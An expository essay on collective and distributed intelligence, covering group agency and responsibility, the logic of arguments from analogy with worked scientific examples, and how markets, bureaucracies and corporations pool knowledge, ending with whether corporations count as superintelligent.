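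Defenders of the systems reply can say that this is a similar mistake in the other direction. The rule-following system is now only a process within the man, and a process within a person can have features that the person lacks. His visual system detects edges, for example, but he may have no idea how to do so. But the defenders still have no proof that the system understands. Their only evidence is its good answers, which Searle argues may not be enough.

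The man could be replaced by a thousand clerks, each of whom has one page of the rulebook and passes slips of paper to the others. None of them knows Chinese, and the answers depend on how the clerks are organised. Ludwig could say that whoever wrote the rules understood Chinese and solved the problem, as the university planners did with their lawn. That answer would fail if the rules had arisen without an author who knew Chinese. The clerks would then be a much better candidate for group-level understanding than any court, because each judge in a court already understands the case, and Rupert can explain the verdict by pointing to the judges.

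### Group agents and artificial ones

List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings accordingly. The definition does not include understanding or consciousness. He gives the example of someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes to get it. A firm might represent its sales in a forecast, set a profit target, and close a shop to reach it.

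List appeals to social science to argue that some groups really are agents. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with beliefs and goals, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If we can't explain their behaviour any other way, he argues, we have a provisional reason to think that they are agents, just as we have reason to believe in gravity because explanations in physics require it. The argument doesn't extend to pedestrians in a street, or even to workers on strike, because their individual agency explains what they do together.

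Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, replies that a useful theory of firms may use the word "belief" for something quite different from a person's belief, just as people use "jade" for two different minerals. Functionalists, including List, hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays among other states. If the description of that role includes links with fear, perception and dreaming, firms don't have beliefs. If it leaves out most of these links, firms may have beliefs, but the description may explain little. Rupert wants evidence that firms' states and people's beliefs are of the same kind, and predicting firms' behavior successfully doesn't provide it.

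List sees a parallel with AI, since both firms and some AI systems can be goal-directed agents distinct from any individual human. He calls group agents a special case of AI, with people in place of electronic hardware. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it can pass for human in conversation, and Daniel Dennett proposed counting something as an agent if we can usefully predict it by treating it as one. List thinks that passing such tests is evidence of agency, but that agency itself consists in meeting the three conditions.

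List uses the parallel mainly to discuss responsibility. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List suggests that holding the company itself responsible could close such a gap, provided the company can make moral judgements about its choices and has the necessary information and control. He tentatively extends this to AI systems, and argues that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems or their legal representatives are fit to be held responsible. He also suggests that some systems might have limited legal rights, as companies do. He regards conscious AI as very hypothetical.

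List acknowledges that companies and AI systems differ in an important way. A company can't act unless some of its members act, whereas people may design an AI system and then leave it to run. Several AI agents working together also don't necessarily form a group agent. The group as a whole would have to meet the three conditions, and List notes that computer scientists who study multi-agent systems have paid more attention to how the agents interact than to whether the group is itself an agent. His argument also doesn't show that a group of AI agents would be more capable than a single one, since a company can be fully responsible for its decisions and still make terrible ones.

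### When the group has to be a thinker

Most uses of "distributed intelligence" don't require the group itself to think. An officer can compare position fixes to see whether a third bearing makes a navigation team more reliable, a psychologist can measure whether a group outperforms its best member, and an engineer can find out which connections matter. None of them has to decide who or what does the thinking. Theiner ranks claims about group cognition by strength. The weakest is that a group is a cognitive system, a stronger one is that it carries out cognitive processes, and the strongest is that it has cognitive states such as beliefs. Evidence of organised problem-solving may support the weakest claim without supporting the strongest.

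"The team remembers how to build the radio" can mean that the members can build one together by drawing on what each remembers, which Ludwig can accept. It can also mean that the team has a memory in addition to theirs. For that to be true, the group itself would have to think, and the experiments don't show that it does.

Some claims depend on the group being an agent. Blaming a company, and not just its managers, for deciding to ignore a safety warning assumes that the company made a decision of its own. List's functional kind of agency may be enough for that, though Rupert would still ask what the company's decision explains. Saying that the company understood the danger requires more than functional agency, and saying that it felt guilty requires still more. The discursive dilemma shows how a company might reach a verdict that none of its directors holds, but it gives no reason to think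 that the company itself could feel guilty about it.

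## What an argument from analogy can establish

List's comparison of firms with AI systems and Watson and Levin's comparison of living tissue with brains are both analogies. An argument from analogy goes further by inferring from the known similarities between two things that they share another. People argue this way when they use the achievements of human groups to predict what groups of AI agents will be able to do. Such arguments have led scientists to discoveries, but some have misled them for years.

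### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form:

- *S* is similar to *T* in certain known respects.
- *S* has a further feature *Q*.
- Therefore *T* also has *Q*, or some feature similar to *Q*.

*S* is the source, the system people argue from and usually know better. *T* is the target, the system they want to learn about. The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, so the argument can support it without proving it.

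In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have living things on them. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out arguments like this in two columns. For Mars, the table looks like this:

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
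|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
| turns on an axis | turns on an axis |
| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | may support life (inferred) |

(Reid wrote about the planets in general. Nobody knew that Mars had moons until 1877.)

Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the two columns. Vertical relations are the links inside one column, such as any causal connection on Earth between having a moon and supporting life. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the kinds of features in the rows. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, and the negative analogy of the known differences, such as the greater cold on Mars. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, such as life, since we don't yet know whether Mars has it.

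### Why counting similarities fails

John Stuart Mill judged an argument from analogy partly by how many known properties the two things share. If they agree in nine out of ten, he thought, the probability that they agree in another is 0.9, provided we know a good deal about both. He dismissed Reid's argument because people knew so little about the planets.

The proportion of properties that two things share depends on how one lists the properties. Earth and Mars both turn on an axis, which counts as one similarity, or as three if someone instead lists sunrise, sunset and the alternation of day and night. The listed properties also aren't a random sample, since an advocate of the analogy looks for similarities and a critic looks for differences.

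Some similarities also give no support to an argument from analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. For example, if one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third, and the same holds for lines and length. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

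A similarity matters only if, in the source, it is related to the feature we want to infer. This is why the inference depends on the vertical relation. For example, Reid's table counts having moons as a similarity. Easwaran, reviewing the philosopher Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, mentions the conjecture that life on Earth began in tide pools. If that is right, Earth's moon matters because it raises tides, and the moons of Mars are too small to have done so. The row on moons would then contain an important difference.

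A real similarity can even count against an analogy's conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But it was probably a better place for life then, because cold makes life harder to sustain.

Hesse required the vertical relation to be causal, and she rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack an essential feature of the source. Her causal condition seems too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he suggested that it would attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." He knew of no cause connecting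 the twelve properties with attraction to points, only that they occurred together in the laboratory. Mathematicians also argue well by analogy without appealing to causes. The link between properties can be statistical or logical, but there has to be some reason to think it exists.

### The jobs an analogy can do

An analogy can be useful without supporting any conclusion. For example, the voltage across a wire equals the current times the resistance, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the flow of water times a constant. A teacher can use the pipe to explain resistance, and the explanation succeeds if the students understand it.

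Analogies can also suggest a hypothesis. Charles Darwin wrote in a letter that the breeding of domestic animals and plants, together with what he knew of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He then asked whether it could explain a large number of facts, and his case rested mostly on the answer. (Some historians dispute this reading of his argument.)

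A third use of analogy is to show that something is possible. Microbes live in Antarctica, so life can survive in such cold. One example is enough to show this, but it doesn't show whether anything lives on Mars.

Stronger uses of analogy involve probability. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, which builds on Bartha's theory, distinguishes three grades of support. Let *H* be a hypothesis about the target and *E* a new observation, typically of the source. Pr(*H*) is the probability of *H* before the observation, and Pr(*H* | *E*) is its probability afterwards.

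| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | Pr(*H*) is not negligible |
| Incremental confirmation | Pr(*H* \| *E*) > Pr(*H*) |
| Strong confirmation | Pr(*H* \| *E*) > *r*, where *r* is a chosen threshold |

The paper explains the middle grade with two boxes. Someone tosses a coin and puts a coin biased towards heads in each box if it lands heads, or a coin biased towards tails in each if it lands tails. Suppose the first toss is fair and each biased coin lands on its favoured side 80% of the time. Someone then takes one box away unopened. The probability that it holds a heads-biased coin is 0.5. If the coin from the other box lands heads, the probability rises to 0.8. After three heads in a row, it is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 0.985, which would pass a threshold of 0.95.

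Nobody has looked inside the missing box, so all of this support depends on knowing how the boxes were filled. If a separate toss had decided what went into each, three heads from one coin would be no evidence about the other. Physicists face this problem when they study laboratory systems that mimic black holes. They hope to confirm that black holes emit Hawking radiation, which nobody can detect from Earth. Critics reply that the experiments can't confirm this unless we already have good reason to think that the laboratory systems and real black holes obey the same laws in the relevant respects.

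The boxes also show why a list like Reid's rarely confirms anything. His similarities were already known, so listing them added no new observation. They could help someone judge at the outset how plausible life on Mars was. A new experiment on the source can provide confirmation because its result could have been different.

The archaeologist Christopher Donnan learned that potters in modern Peru mark their pots to show who owns them when several people share a kiln. Ancient Moche pots from the same region have similar marks, and he proposed that these served the same purpose. He claimed only that this explanation was plausible, since potters might make such marks for other reasons.

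Research on mice can reach the middle grade. About 99% of human genes have a counterpart in mice, but this overlap is not enough for studying spinal muscular atrophy, a disease in which the nerve cells that control muscles die. Humans have a gene called SMN1 and up to four copies of an imperfect backup, SMN2. When SMN1 is faulty, the disease progresses more slowly in people with more working SMN2. Mice have a counterpart to SMN1 but no backup, so they are either healthy or die as embryos. Researchers therefore delete one copy of the mouse gene and alter the other to resemble faulty human versions of SMN2. The altered mice develop the disease, and experiments on them have helped produce treatments for people. Researchers had to build the relevant vertical relation into the source, the mouse, because its overall genetic similarity to humans didn't provide that relation.

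Ship models provide strong confirmation. Shipbuilders already used them before the English engineer William Froude began his experiments in the 19th century, but their predictions were unreliable. Froude found that the speed of the model has to suit its size. The important quantity is

*F* = *v*/√(*gl*),

where *v* is the speed, *l* is the length of the hull and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If a model and a ship have the same *F*, the resistance they meet from waves and eddies is in the ratio of the cubes of their lengths. To represent a 100-metre ship moving at 10 metres per second, a 4-metre model has to move at 10/√25, or 2 metres per second. If waves and eddies then resist the model with a force of 10 newtons, they will resist the ship with about 25³ × 10, or 156,250 newtons. The prediction is reliable because a well-tested law covers both hulls.

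### General criteria or local facts?

Froude's law applies to ships, but Bartha proposes two requirements for analogies on any subject. The source must have a clear connection, which he calls the prior association, between the known similarities and the feature to be inferred. There must also be a potential for generalisation, meaning no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

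To assess an argument from analogy, one identifies the critical features of the source, which are those essential to the connection the argument relies on. The conclusion is plausible if the target shares at least one critical feature and isn't known to lack any of the others. For example, a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. By analogy, a cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. If the sides of the rectangle are *x* and *y*, and *x* + *y* = *c*, the area is *x*(*c* − *x*), which is greatest when *x* = *c*/2. This proof uses a formula for area, a fixed perimeter and a method for finding the maximum of a function. Boxes have corresponding formulas, and a similar method works for functions of two variables. The conjecture is therefore plausible (it is also true), although a rectangle and a box differ in many ways.

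Bartha's standard for plausibility is low, which worried Easwaran until he reached the book's argument about used cars. Suppose a buyer is still considering a car she knows is a red 2006 Toyota Prius. She should also still consider a car she knows only is a red Toyota, because for all she knows it is just as good. This gives her a reason to find out more about the second car, but not to buy it. Likewise, plausibility in Bartha's sense justifies investigation but not belief. Awkwardly, ignorance makes the test easier to pass, since someone who knows little about the target will know of few critical differences.

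The philosopher John Norton thinks it is a mistake to search for general criteria for good analogical inferences. On his view, only facts about the particular subject can justify such an inference. The relevant fact has to cover both source and target, and he calls it the fact of analogy. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope bright points appear on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, and later merge with the lit area. He inferred that they were mountain peaks, because on Earth the rising sun lights the peaks before the plains. According to Norton, the inference works because straight rays of sunlight make shadows in the same way on both bodies. Once we know that, listing similarities between the Earth and the moon adds no support to the inference.

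Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal rule of analogical inference exists and that Norton explains Galileo's reasoning well. He objects that in many other cases nobody knows the fact of analogy yet. A mathematician can see that the conjecture about boxes is plausible before anyone has stated a theorem covering both rectangles and boxes. The analogy may help her find that theorem, so the theorem can't be what justifies the analogy. Norton's account would leave such an argument without any justification.

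A defender of Norton could answer that the mathematician has only made a promising guess, which needs no licence. The disagreement is then about whether a good reason to investigate counts as support. It matters less for the higher grades of support. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* accepts that strong confirmation requires a well-supported generalisation covering both systems, and that incremental confirmation requires at least a broad one, which researchers refine with particular facts. Using an analogy as more than a reason to investigate therefore requires the kind of local knowledge that Norton asks for.

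### Vibrating strings and the light from hydrogen

Bartha's main example of an analogy without a known fact behind it comes from 19th-century physics. Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few separate frequencies, which appear in a spectrum as bright lines. A stretched string also vibrates only at certain frequencies, and physicists understood why. If its lowest frequency is *f*₁, the others are whole multiples of it:

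*f*ₙ = *n* *f*₁, for *n* = 1, 2, 3, …

Around 1870 George Stokes suggested that the lines in a spectrum might arise because atoms vibrate like strings or tuning forks. If so, the frequencies of the lines should be in simple whole-number ratios.

In 1871 George Stoney found that three of hydrogen's lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32, as if they were harmonics of a vibrating string. With modern values for the wavelengths, 656.3, 486.1 and 410.2 nanometres, the ratios agree to about three decimal places. But 20, 27 and 32 aren't simple numbers, and many of the lines that the theory predicted were missing, including those at the multiples from 21 to 26 and from 28 to 31. Hydrogen also has a line at 434.0 nanometres, which is at about 30.24 on the same scale and so isn't a whole multiple.

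In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found that the frequencies are proportional to 1/4 − 1/*n*². For *n* = 3, 4 and 6, this gives 5/36, 3/16 and 2/9, or 20/144, 27/144 and 32/144. Stoney's ratios were correct, but they didn't come from multiples of a lowest frequency. The line that didn't fit has *n* = 5. Quantum theory later explained the formula through jumps between energy levels in the atom.

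For many years physicists searched spectra for the patterns that a vibrating body would produce. The analogy guided their search, but it also made other patterns easier to overlook. It was reasonable to try at first, because spectral lines and the tones of a vibrating body both have separate frequencies, and nobody knew of a critical difference between the two systems. By Bartha's criteria, the analogy failed when the lines turned out not to have the ratios it required.

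### Honeybees and neurons

In *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues (2009) compared groups of honeybee scouts, which build up support for rival nest sites, with populations of neurons, which accumulate evidence for rival options in models of the primate brain. Most scouts visit only one site (*How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*), so the sites are compared mainly through competition among the groups.

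The neural models inspired the team's models of insect colonies, according to the University of Sheffield's project page, *Optimal Collective Decision-Making in Social Insect Colonies*. The team showed that simple colony models could, like the neural ones, achieve the best possible compromise between speed and accuracy, and it planned experiments to test the predictions on real ants and bees.

Many of the neural models also include the lateral inhibition that Goldstone and Theiner describe, here called cross inhibition. The more active a population is, the more strongly it suppresses the others. It was not yet known whether swarms had anything like this, so it belonged to the neutral analogy. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) looked for it because it is important in the models of brains.

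The "stop signal" was a good candidate. Foraging bees were known to use it against nestmates whose waggle dances advertise dangerous food sources. The signaller butts the dancer with her head and vibrates for a fraction of a second. Close-up recordings showed that scouts in swarms used the signal too. Of 40 dancers, 23 received stop signals, 109 in total. In further recordings, the signals were concentrated near the ends of dances, even long ones, which suggests that the signals helped to end the dances.

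The researchers then took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nesting holes and gave each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked the scouts visiting one box with pink paint and those visiting the other with yellow. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts for the rival box and 24 from scouts for their own. Before the decision, 66% of dancers in these swarms received stop signals, compared with 26% in two other swarms that had only one box. Once a swarm had chosen, scouts sent stop signals to dancers for both boxes without favouring their own, probably to gather everyone for the flight.

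A mathematical model shows why it matters whom the scouts stop. Let *A* and *B* be the shares of scouts committed to two equally good sites, and *U* the share still uncommitted. With the equations in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a later study of the same process, *A* changes at the rate

*dA*/*dt* = γ*U* − α*A* + ρ*UA* − β*AB*.

The four terms stand for scouts who discover the site themselves, scouts who lose interest, scouts whom dancers recruit, and scouts whom the other side stops. *B* follows the same equation with the letters exchanged. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

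*d*(*A* − *B*)/*dt* = (ρ*U* − α)(*A* − *B*).

A small lead therefore grows if ρ*U* is greater than α and shrinks if it is smaller. In a deadlock *A* equals *B* and neither is changing, so the first equation becomes

(ρ*U* − α)*A* = β*A*² − γ*U*.

Without stop signals, β is zero and the right-hand side is negative, so any lead shrinks and the swarm stays deadlocked. If stop signals remove scouts from each side faster than new ones discover the sites, the right-hand side is positive, and a tiny lead for either site can grow into a decision.

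The 2009 work had relied on a different mechanism, in which scouts directly converted supporters of the rival site. Seeley and colleagues showed that this model deadlocks over equal sites if scouts lose interest at even a very low rate. They showed that a model in which scouts stop every dancer they meet, including those on their own side, also deadlocks. Similar mathematics had suggested to the researchers that groups of scouts compete, but they had to observe the bees to find out how.

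The bee researchers had two advantages over Stokes and Stoney. They already knew the main parts of the swarm and could watch them at work, so they could match populations of neurons with groups of scouts, and a threshold of activity with a quorum at the nest site. They could also check for the inhibitory signal that the analogy predicted, separately from the decisions the signal was meant to explain. Nobody in 1871 could look inside an atom for a vibrating part. The only evidence that atoms behaved like strings was the pattern of spectral lines that the analogy was supposed to explain, and other laws could produce much of that pattern. Still, both analogies were plausible before the tests, and the researchers might have found no inhibitory signal in bees.

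Neurons and bees still differ in important ways. Neurons are simple compared with individual insects, as a University of Bristol press release on the 2009 paper pointed out. The stop signals are good evidence that swarms have cross inhibition, but much weaker evidence about why brains and swarms came to be organised alike. Seeley and colleagues wrote that it was "tempting to think" that both arrived at this organisation because it makes decisions highly reliable. The University of Bristol's press release on their study, *House-hunting honey bees shed light on how human brains come to a decision*, called the same idea "very likely indeed".

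## What markets, bureaucracies and firms show about the structure

The comparison between swarms and brains succeeded largely because biologists knew which bees held which information and how the bees affected one another. Anyone who argues from human collectives to other systems needs the same kind of knowledge about those collectives. Markets, bureaucracies and firms all combine knowledge scattered across many people, but they compress it in different ways and are prone to different mistakes.

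### Markets and the price of tin

Hayek argued against central planning of economies. He accepted that a government could perhaps collect scientific knowledge by appointing the right experts. But an economy also depends on what he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts soon go out of date. Statistics also omit them, because a statistician has to lump together goods that differ in location or quality. Hayek therefore wanted the people on the spot to make the decisions, and he argued that prices let them take account of the rest of the economy.

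Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a source of supply disappears, or someone finds a valuable new use for the metal. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Users economise, and some switch to substitutes, which makes those scarcer too, so the people who use the substitutes also adjust. Hardly any of them know what started it, and Hayek thought it very significant that they don't need to know which of the two causes it was.

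An example with invented figures shows why. Five manufacturers each want a tonne of tin, and each knows only how much that tonne is worth to its own business:

| Manufacturer | Most it would pay for a tonne |
|---|---|
| Solder maker | £900 |
| Cannery | £800 |
| Bell foundry | £700 |
| Toy maker | £500 |
| Button maker | £400 |

If the mines supply five tonnes, all of it sells at £400 a tonne. If a mine then floods and only three tonnes arrive, the buyers bid against one another until the toy maker and the button maker drop out, at a price between £500 and £700. Those two lose £900 in value between them. If an official had instead cut everyone to three fifths of a tonne, the total loss would have been £1,320, assuming that part of a tonne is worth a proportionate amount.

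Now suppose that no mine floods, but an electronics firm enters the market, willing to pay £1,000 a tonne for two tonnes. Buyers want seven tonnes, and only five are available. The price again settles between £500 and £700, and the same two manufacturers drop out. They respond correctly in both cases, although they can't tell which one has occurred. A planner could reach the same result only by learning all the figures, and the manufacturers would have a reason to exaggerate theirs. In the market, a manufacturer who acts on an exaggerated figure can end up paying more for a tonne than it is worth to them.

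This is distributed problem-solving through interaction, because each decision to buy or not affects the price everyone else faces. As on the *Palau*, nobody performs the whole calculation, but the manufacturers, unlike the crew, have no shared aim, and nobody designed their roles.

The price doesn't include the reason for the shortage. This usually saves everyone trouble, but sometimes the reason matters. The toy maker should wait if the flooded mine will reopen in a fortnight, but start designing plastic toys if it will never reopen, and today's price might be the same in both cases. Contracts for later delivery partly solve this problem, since their prices reflect how long traders expect the shortage to last.

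The price also measures only what people are willing and able to pay. A hospital with a small budget would drop out just as the button maker did. Farrell (2023) notes in *Shoggoths amongst us* that Hayek admitted, and even celebrated, that markets are incapable of justice. So the market solves the problem of who should get the tin only if the tin should go to whoever is willing and able to pay for it.

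Hayek claimed only that people "move in the right direction". He said that their adjustments are probably never perfect and work less well when prices are rigid. In his account, people correct errors by making new arrangements every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver.

### When a rising price attracts buyers

A rise in the price of tin makes people buy less of it, which limits the rise. In a bubble, people respond to a rise by buying more, because they hope to sell at a still higher price. Suppose the rent from a house justifies a price of £200,000, and the price goes up by £10,000 by chance. Buyers expect the trend to continue, and their purchases make each year's rise 1.2 times the last, so the next rises are £12,000 and £14,400. After ten rises the house costs about £460,000, although the rent hasn't changed. If buyers then stop expecting rises, only the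 rent supports the price.

The tin users each bring their own information to the market about what they need the metal for. People who buy a house only because its price is rising add no information about the house. They resemble scout bees that dance for a site without inspecting it, so an early mistake can spread. Someone who sees the mistake may be unable to correct it, because they can run out of money betting against a bubble before the price falls. Hayek's argument still holds for cases like tin, but having a price is not enough, because the argument also depends on what the buyers are responding to.

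*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure before the financial crisis of 2008. Central banks summarised the financial economy in a few key variables. These made the economy look stable while trouble built up in the housing market, to which the banks paid little attention. The article also mentions carbon emissions, whose harm to other people may not appear in market prices at all. In that case the market doesn't correct its own error, however freely prices move. A carbon tax can add the harm to the price, but a state has to impose the tax.

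Even a well-functioning market can do only some kinds of work. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that nobody knows how to get an asset market to design a nuclear plant. Traders can value a company that builds reactors, but engineers have to come up with the design. Market prices, such as the price of tin, are evidence that markets are a powerful way to coordinate people's decisions, but much weaker evidence that markets have general intelligence.

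### Records, categories and rules

In a bureaucracy, officials with defined jobs apply written rules to cases and keep records of what they decide. They use categories to compress the scattered information about those cases, such as the circumstances of millions of taxpayers. Tax officials know very little about a family beyond its income, address and number of children, but two officials who have never met can use those facts to reach the same decision. The files also remain when officials retire, so a bureaucracy's memory can outlast all of its members.

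The anthropologist James Scott described this as making society "legible" to the state. He deplored what officials lose when they replace local knowledge with categories, and the harm people suffer when leaders impose those categories on them, whether or not the categories fit. As Farrell notes, Scott also accepted that large-scale liberal democracy needs such categories.

This loss of information can benefit particular people. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) takes an example from William Cronon's history of Chicago. In the nineteenth century, grain merchants began to sort grain into grades so that buyers could order it without inspecting it. Suppose the top grade permits up to 2% dirt. A farmer brings 100 bushels with 4% dirt to a grain elevator, where grain is stored, and the owner pays him the price for a lower grade. The owner then mixes those bushels with 200 that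 have only 1% dirt. All 300 now have 2%, so he can sell them as top grade. (The figures are invented, but elevator owners did mix grain in this way.) Every buyer gets grain that meets the standard, but the grade ignores the difference between 1% and 2%, and the owner profits from that difference. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system was cheating them.

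Bureaucracies make especially serious errors when officials write the reports their superiors use to judge them. Farrell and Shalizi write that China's leaders have rewarded provincial administrators for economic growth, leading lower officials to manipulate the growth figures. Under Mao, provincial statistics exaggerated harvests. The central authorities took crops based on those statistics, and over 30 million people starved to death.

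The *Palau*'s crew could detect a false bearing because a third observation didn't fit with it. A government that relies on one chain of reports has no such check, and adding more levels of officials to the chain won't provide one. Independent inspectors or public complaints might, but lower-level Chinese officials have also forcibly discouraged people from complaining to the central government. In a market, a manufacturer who overstates its need for tin pays for the excess itself, but when officials overstated the harvest, farmers suffered the consequences.

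Officials correct other errors by departing from the plan. If a clerk meets a case that a rule's writers didn't foresee, she can interpret the rule according to its purpose. Farrell and Shalizi also draw on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials achieve an enormous amount of coordination by adjusting to one another. Orders from the top may account for only a small part of it. An organisation chart leaves out many important connections, so it is a poor guide to how a bureaucracy solves problems.

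Good records don't guarantee that anyone will use them. Farrell and Shalizi imagine papers in a field office in Nebraska that would be valuable if someone combined them with statistics from Florida. This is a hidden profile on a much larger scale, and no one has brought together the people who hold the information.

A bureaucracy's goals can also be unclear. Herbert Simon, who studied both administration and AI, and his co-authors discussed the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that had to balance stimulating the economy against giving immediate help to the unemployed. A policy that did more for the economy might do less for people who were out of work that week. There is no neutral way to weigh these goals against each other, so judging the agency's success depends on how much weight one gives to each. Members of a large organisation may still disagree about what counts as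 success.

### Are corporations superintelligent?

A firm trades with outsiders at market prices, but its managers mostly direct the work inside it through instructions, budgets and reports. Information is scattered among the employees, who each know about their own jobs. Managers compress this information when they summarise the work for their superiors, and again when they decide what to tell the staff.

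The economist Glen Weyl gave an example of the second kind of compression in a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. Under the Kaizen system, which Japanese companies adopted after the Second World War, factory workers received selected information about the whole production process and their part in it, which made them better at improving their own step. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers must bet on which information will be useful. Workers on such a line solve part of the problem, unlike those who only carry out an engineer's plan.

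Firms can also leave errors uncorrected for a long time. According to the comment on AI Impacts, a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or corrects some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years. Those investors couldn't profit by making the company act on what they knew.

Kuipers (2012) describes corporations as intelligent agents that already share the planet with individual humans. Calling them superintelligent is a stronger claim. AISafety.info, a website that explains the risks of AI, assesses that claim using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three types of superintelligence: speed (thinking much faster than people do), collective (combining many minds) and quality (thinking that is better in kind).

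According to AISafety.info, corporations come closest to the collective type, though Bostrom reserves that term for systems far more powerful than any human group today. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because people can divide the work into pieces that one person can handle and do them in parallel. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* similarly rates corporations above any individual on work that divides well among many people, and at or below a very able person on other work.

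Simple arithmetic supports the point about speed. Let *s* be the share of a job that people have to do one step after another, and suppose the rest divides perfectly. Then *n* equally fast people can finish the job at most

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times as fast as one person. If a tenth of the job is sequential, ten people are about 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand people are about 9.9 times as fast. No workforce of any size could be more than ten times as fast. This also ignores the time that a thousand people would spend on meetings.

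The claim about depth is harder to assess. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded. Suppose that a problem needs one idea from one person, and that the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If people think independently and each suggests one idea, the expected quality of the best one is as follows:

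| Number of people | Expected quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 158 |

Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. The firm's actual gains are also likely to be smaller than the table shows, because the figures depend on someone recognising the best idea.

But these physicists never talk to each other, and a firm is supposed to do more than collect separate suggestions. A reader commenting on AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* objects that interaction among many human-level minds might imitate a greater mind, and that clever enough organisation might produce depth or even speed. The objection has some force, since it would be a fallacy of composition to infer that a group can't think a deep thought because no member can.

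Reorganising work can also change how much of it is sequential. One person who adds 1,024 numbers has to do 1,023 additions in a row. If 512 people each add a pair, then 256 of them add the results in pairs, and so on, they need only ten rounds. Each round still takes at least as long as one person needs to add two numbers and pass on the answer, which limits how much organisation can increase speed. No comparable limit on depth is known, but the comment gives no example of a firm that has overcome the problem.

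Some of the older experiments that AI Impacts lists fit the sceptical view. In a 1952 study of games like "twenty questions", groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Each question depends on the answers so far, so extra players can't work ahead. In a 1938 study, groups outperformed individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. But these were small groups, not corporations, and even a deep insight like Einstein's may depend on a good deal of collective work. He relied on geometry that other mathematicians had developed, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him with it.

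The comment on AI Impacts proposes a different standard: whether outsiders can find mistakes. When a modern chess program makes a strange move, a grandmaster should assume the move is good, because the program won't make a mistake he could recognise. Corporations don't deserve the same trust, since ordinary observers often spot better ways for them to pursue their own profits. The comment concludes that corporations aren't superintelligences. A reply below it says that an institution might be superior in this way to some people and not others. Both points are reasonable, but a firm whose mistakes investors can spot from outside does not fit the usual idea of a superintelligence.

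### The East India Company

Large corporations have changed the world in ways that no individual could, but this alone does not make them superintelligent, because intelligence is more than the ability to bring about large effects. The English East India Company, which began in 1600 as an association of London merchants and came to rule much of India, had larger effects than almost any other organisation.

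Much of the Company's success had other sources. A royal charter gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia, so its English competitors were breaking the law. It raised capital from many investors, so it could survive losses that would have ruined a single merchant. In 1765, after its military victories, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by about 1800 it had an army of well over 100,000 men, most of them Indian. A cleverer group of merchants without a charter or an army could not have collected those taxes.

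The Company's power grew much faster than its ability to manage its own affairs, and its decisions were often poor. The directors in London waited months for letters from India, so they were usually responding to events long over. Their employees in India traded for private gain, sometimes at the Company's expense. By 1772, seven years after it gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, the Company needed a loan from the British government to avoid bankruptcy.

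*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Its example is the American president, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate, however well or badly he reasons. The Company's power also came from force and legal privilege.

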